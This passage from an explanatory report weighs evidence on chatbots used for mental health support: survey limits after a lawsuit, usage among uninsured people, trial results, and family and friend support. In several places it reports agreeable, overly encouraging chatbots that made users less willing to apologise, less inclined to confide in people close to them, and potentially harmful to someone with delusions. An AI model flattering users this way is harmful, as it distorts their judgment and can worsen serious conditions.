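This is weak evidence that the lawsuit had no effect. The surveys asked about helpfulness, not trust, and only people who had used a chatbot this way could answer, so they missed anyone the news had put off trying one. The first survey had 112 such users and the second 184, too few to detect a fall of a few points. Some respondents in November may also have been rating advice they received before the lawsuit.

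KFF's figures on trust in AI for mental health come from a single poll, six months after the Raines sued, so they can't show a change either. A fall in trust might also have been hard to detect in any survey of the general public, because 84% of adults in KFF's poll hadn't used AI for mental health in the past year, and few of those non-users trusted it for that purpose.

### Whether a chatbot is better than no help

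Many people who use chatbots for support have few alternatives. McBain and colleagues cite figures showing that 40% of American teenagers with major depression receive no mental health care. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Some of that gap reflects age, because uninsured people tend to be younger. But chatbots are also cheap and available at any hour, and some people tell them things they are ashamed to tell anyone else.

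The trials partly support this argument. Chatbots built for therapy reduced depression more than information or a waiting list did, and both are reasonable proxies for no treatment. There is much less evidence for general chatbots. High satisfaction among their users doesn't show that they help, since people also preferred the agreeable chatbot that made them less willing to apologise.

Many users also have people to turn to besides a chatbot. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, about 60% of respondents named family among the sources they usually turned to with a mental health concern, and nearly as many named friends. Only 15% had no friend they could confide in. A chatbot can add to this support, for example by keeping someone company until a friend wakes up, but it may reduce it if the person comes away feeling they have already talked enough. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of such a reduction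 in an experiment with 592 people. Participants who discussed a problem with an agreeable chatbot felt less need to talk it through with someone close to them than those who used a neutral one. They also expected that making that person understand would take more effort.

The answer also depends on the person's problem. An overly encouraging chatbot poses little risk to a lonely person rehearsing a difficult phone call, but it could harm someone who believes that strangers are controlling their thoughts. That person would also be unlikely to recognise the encouragement as an error.
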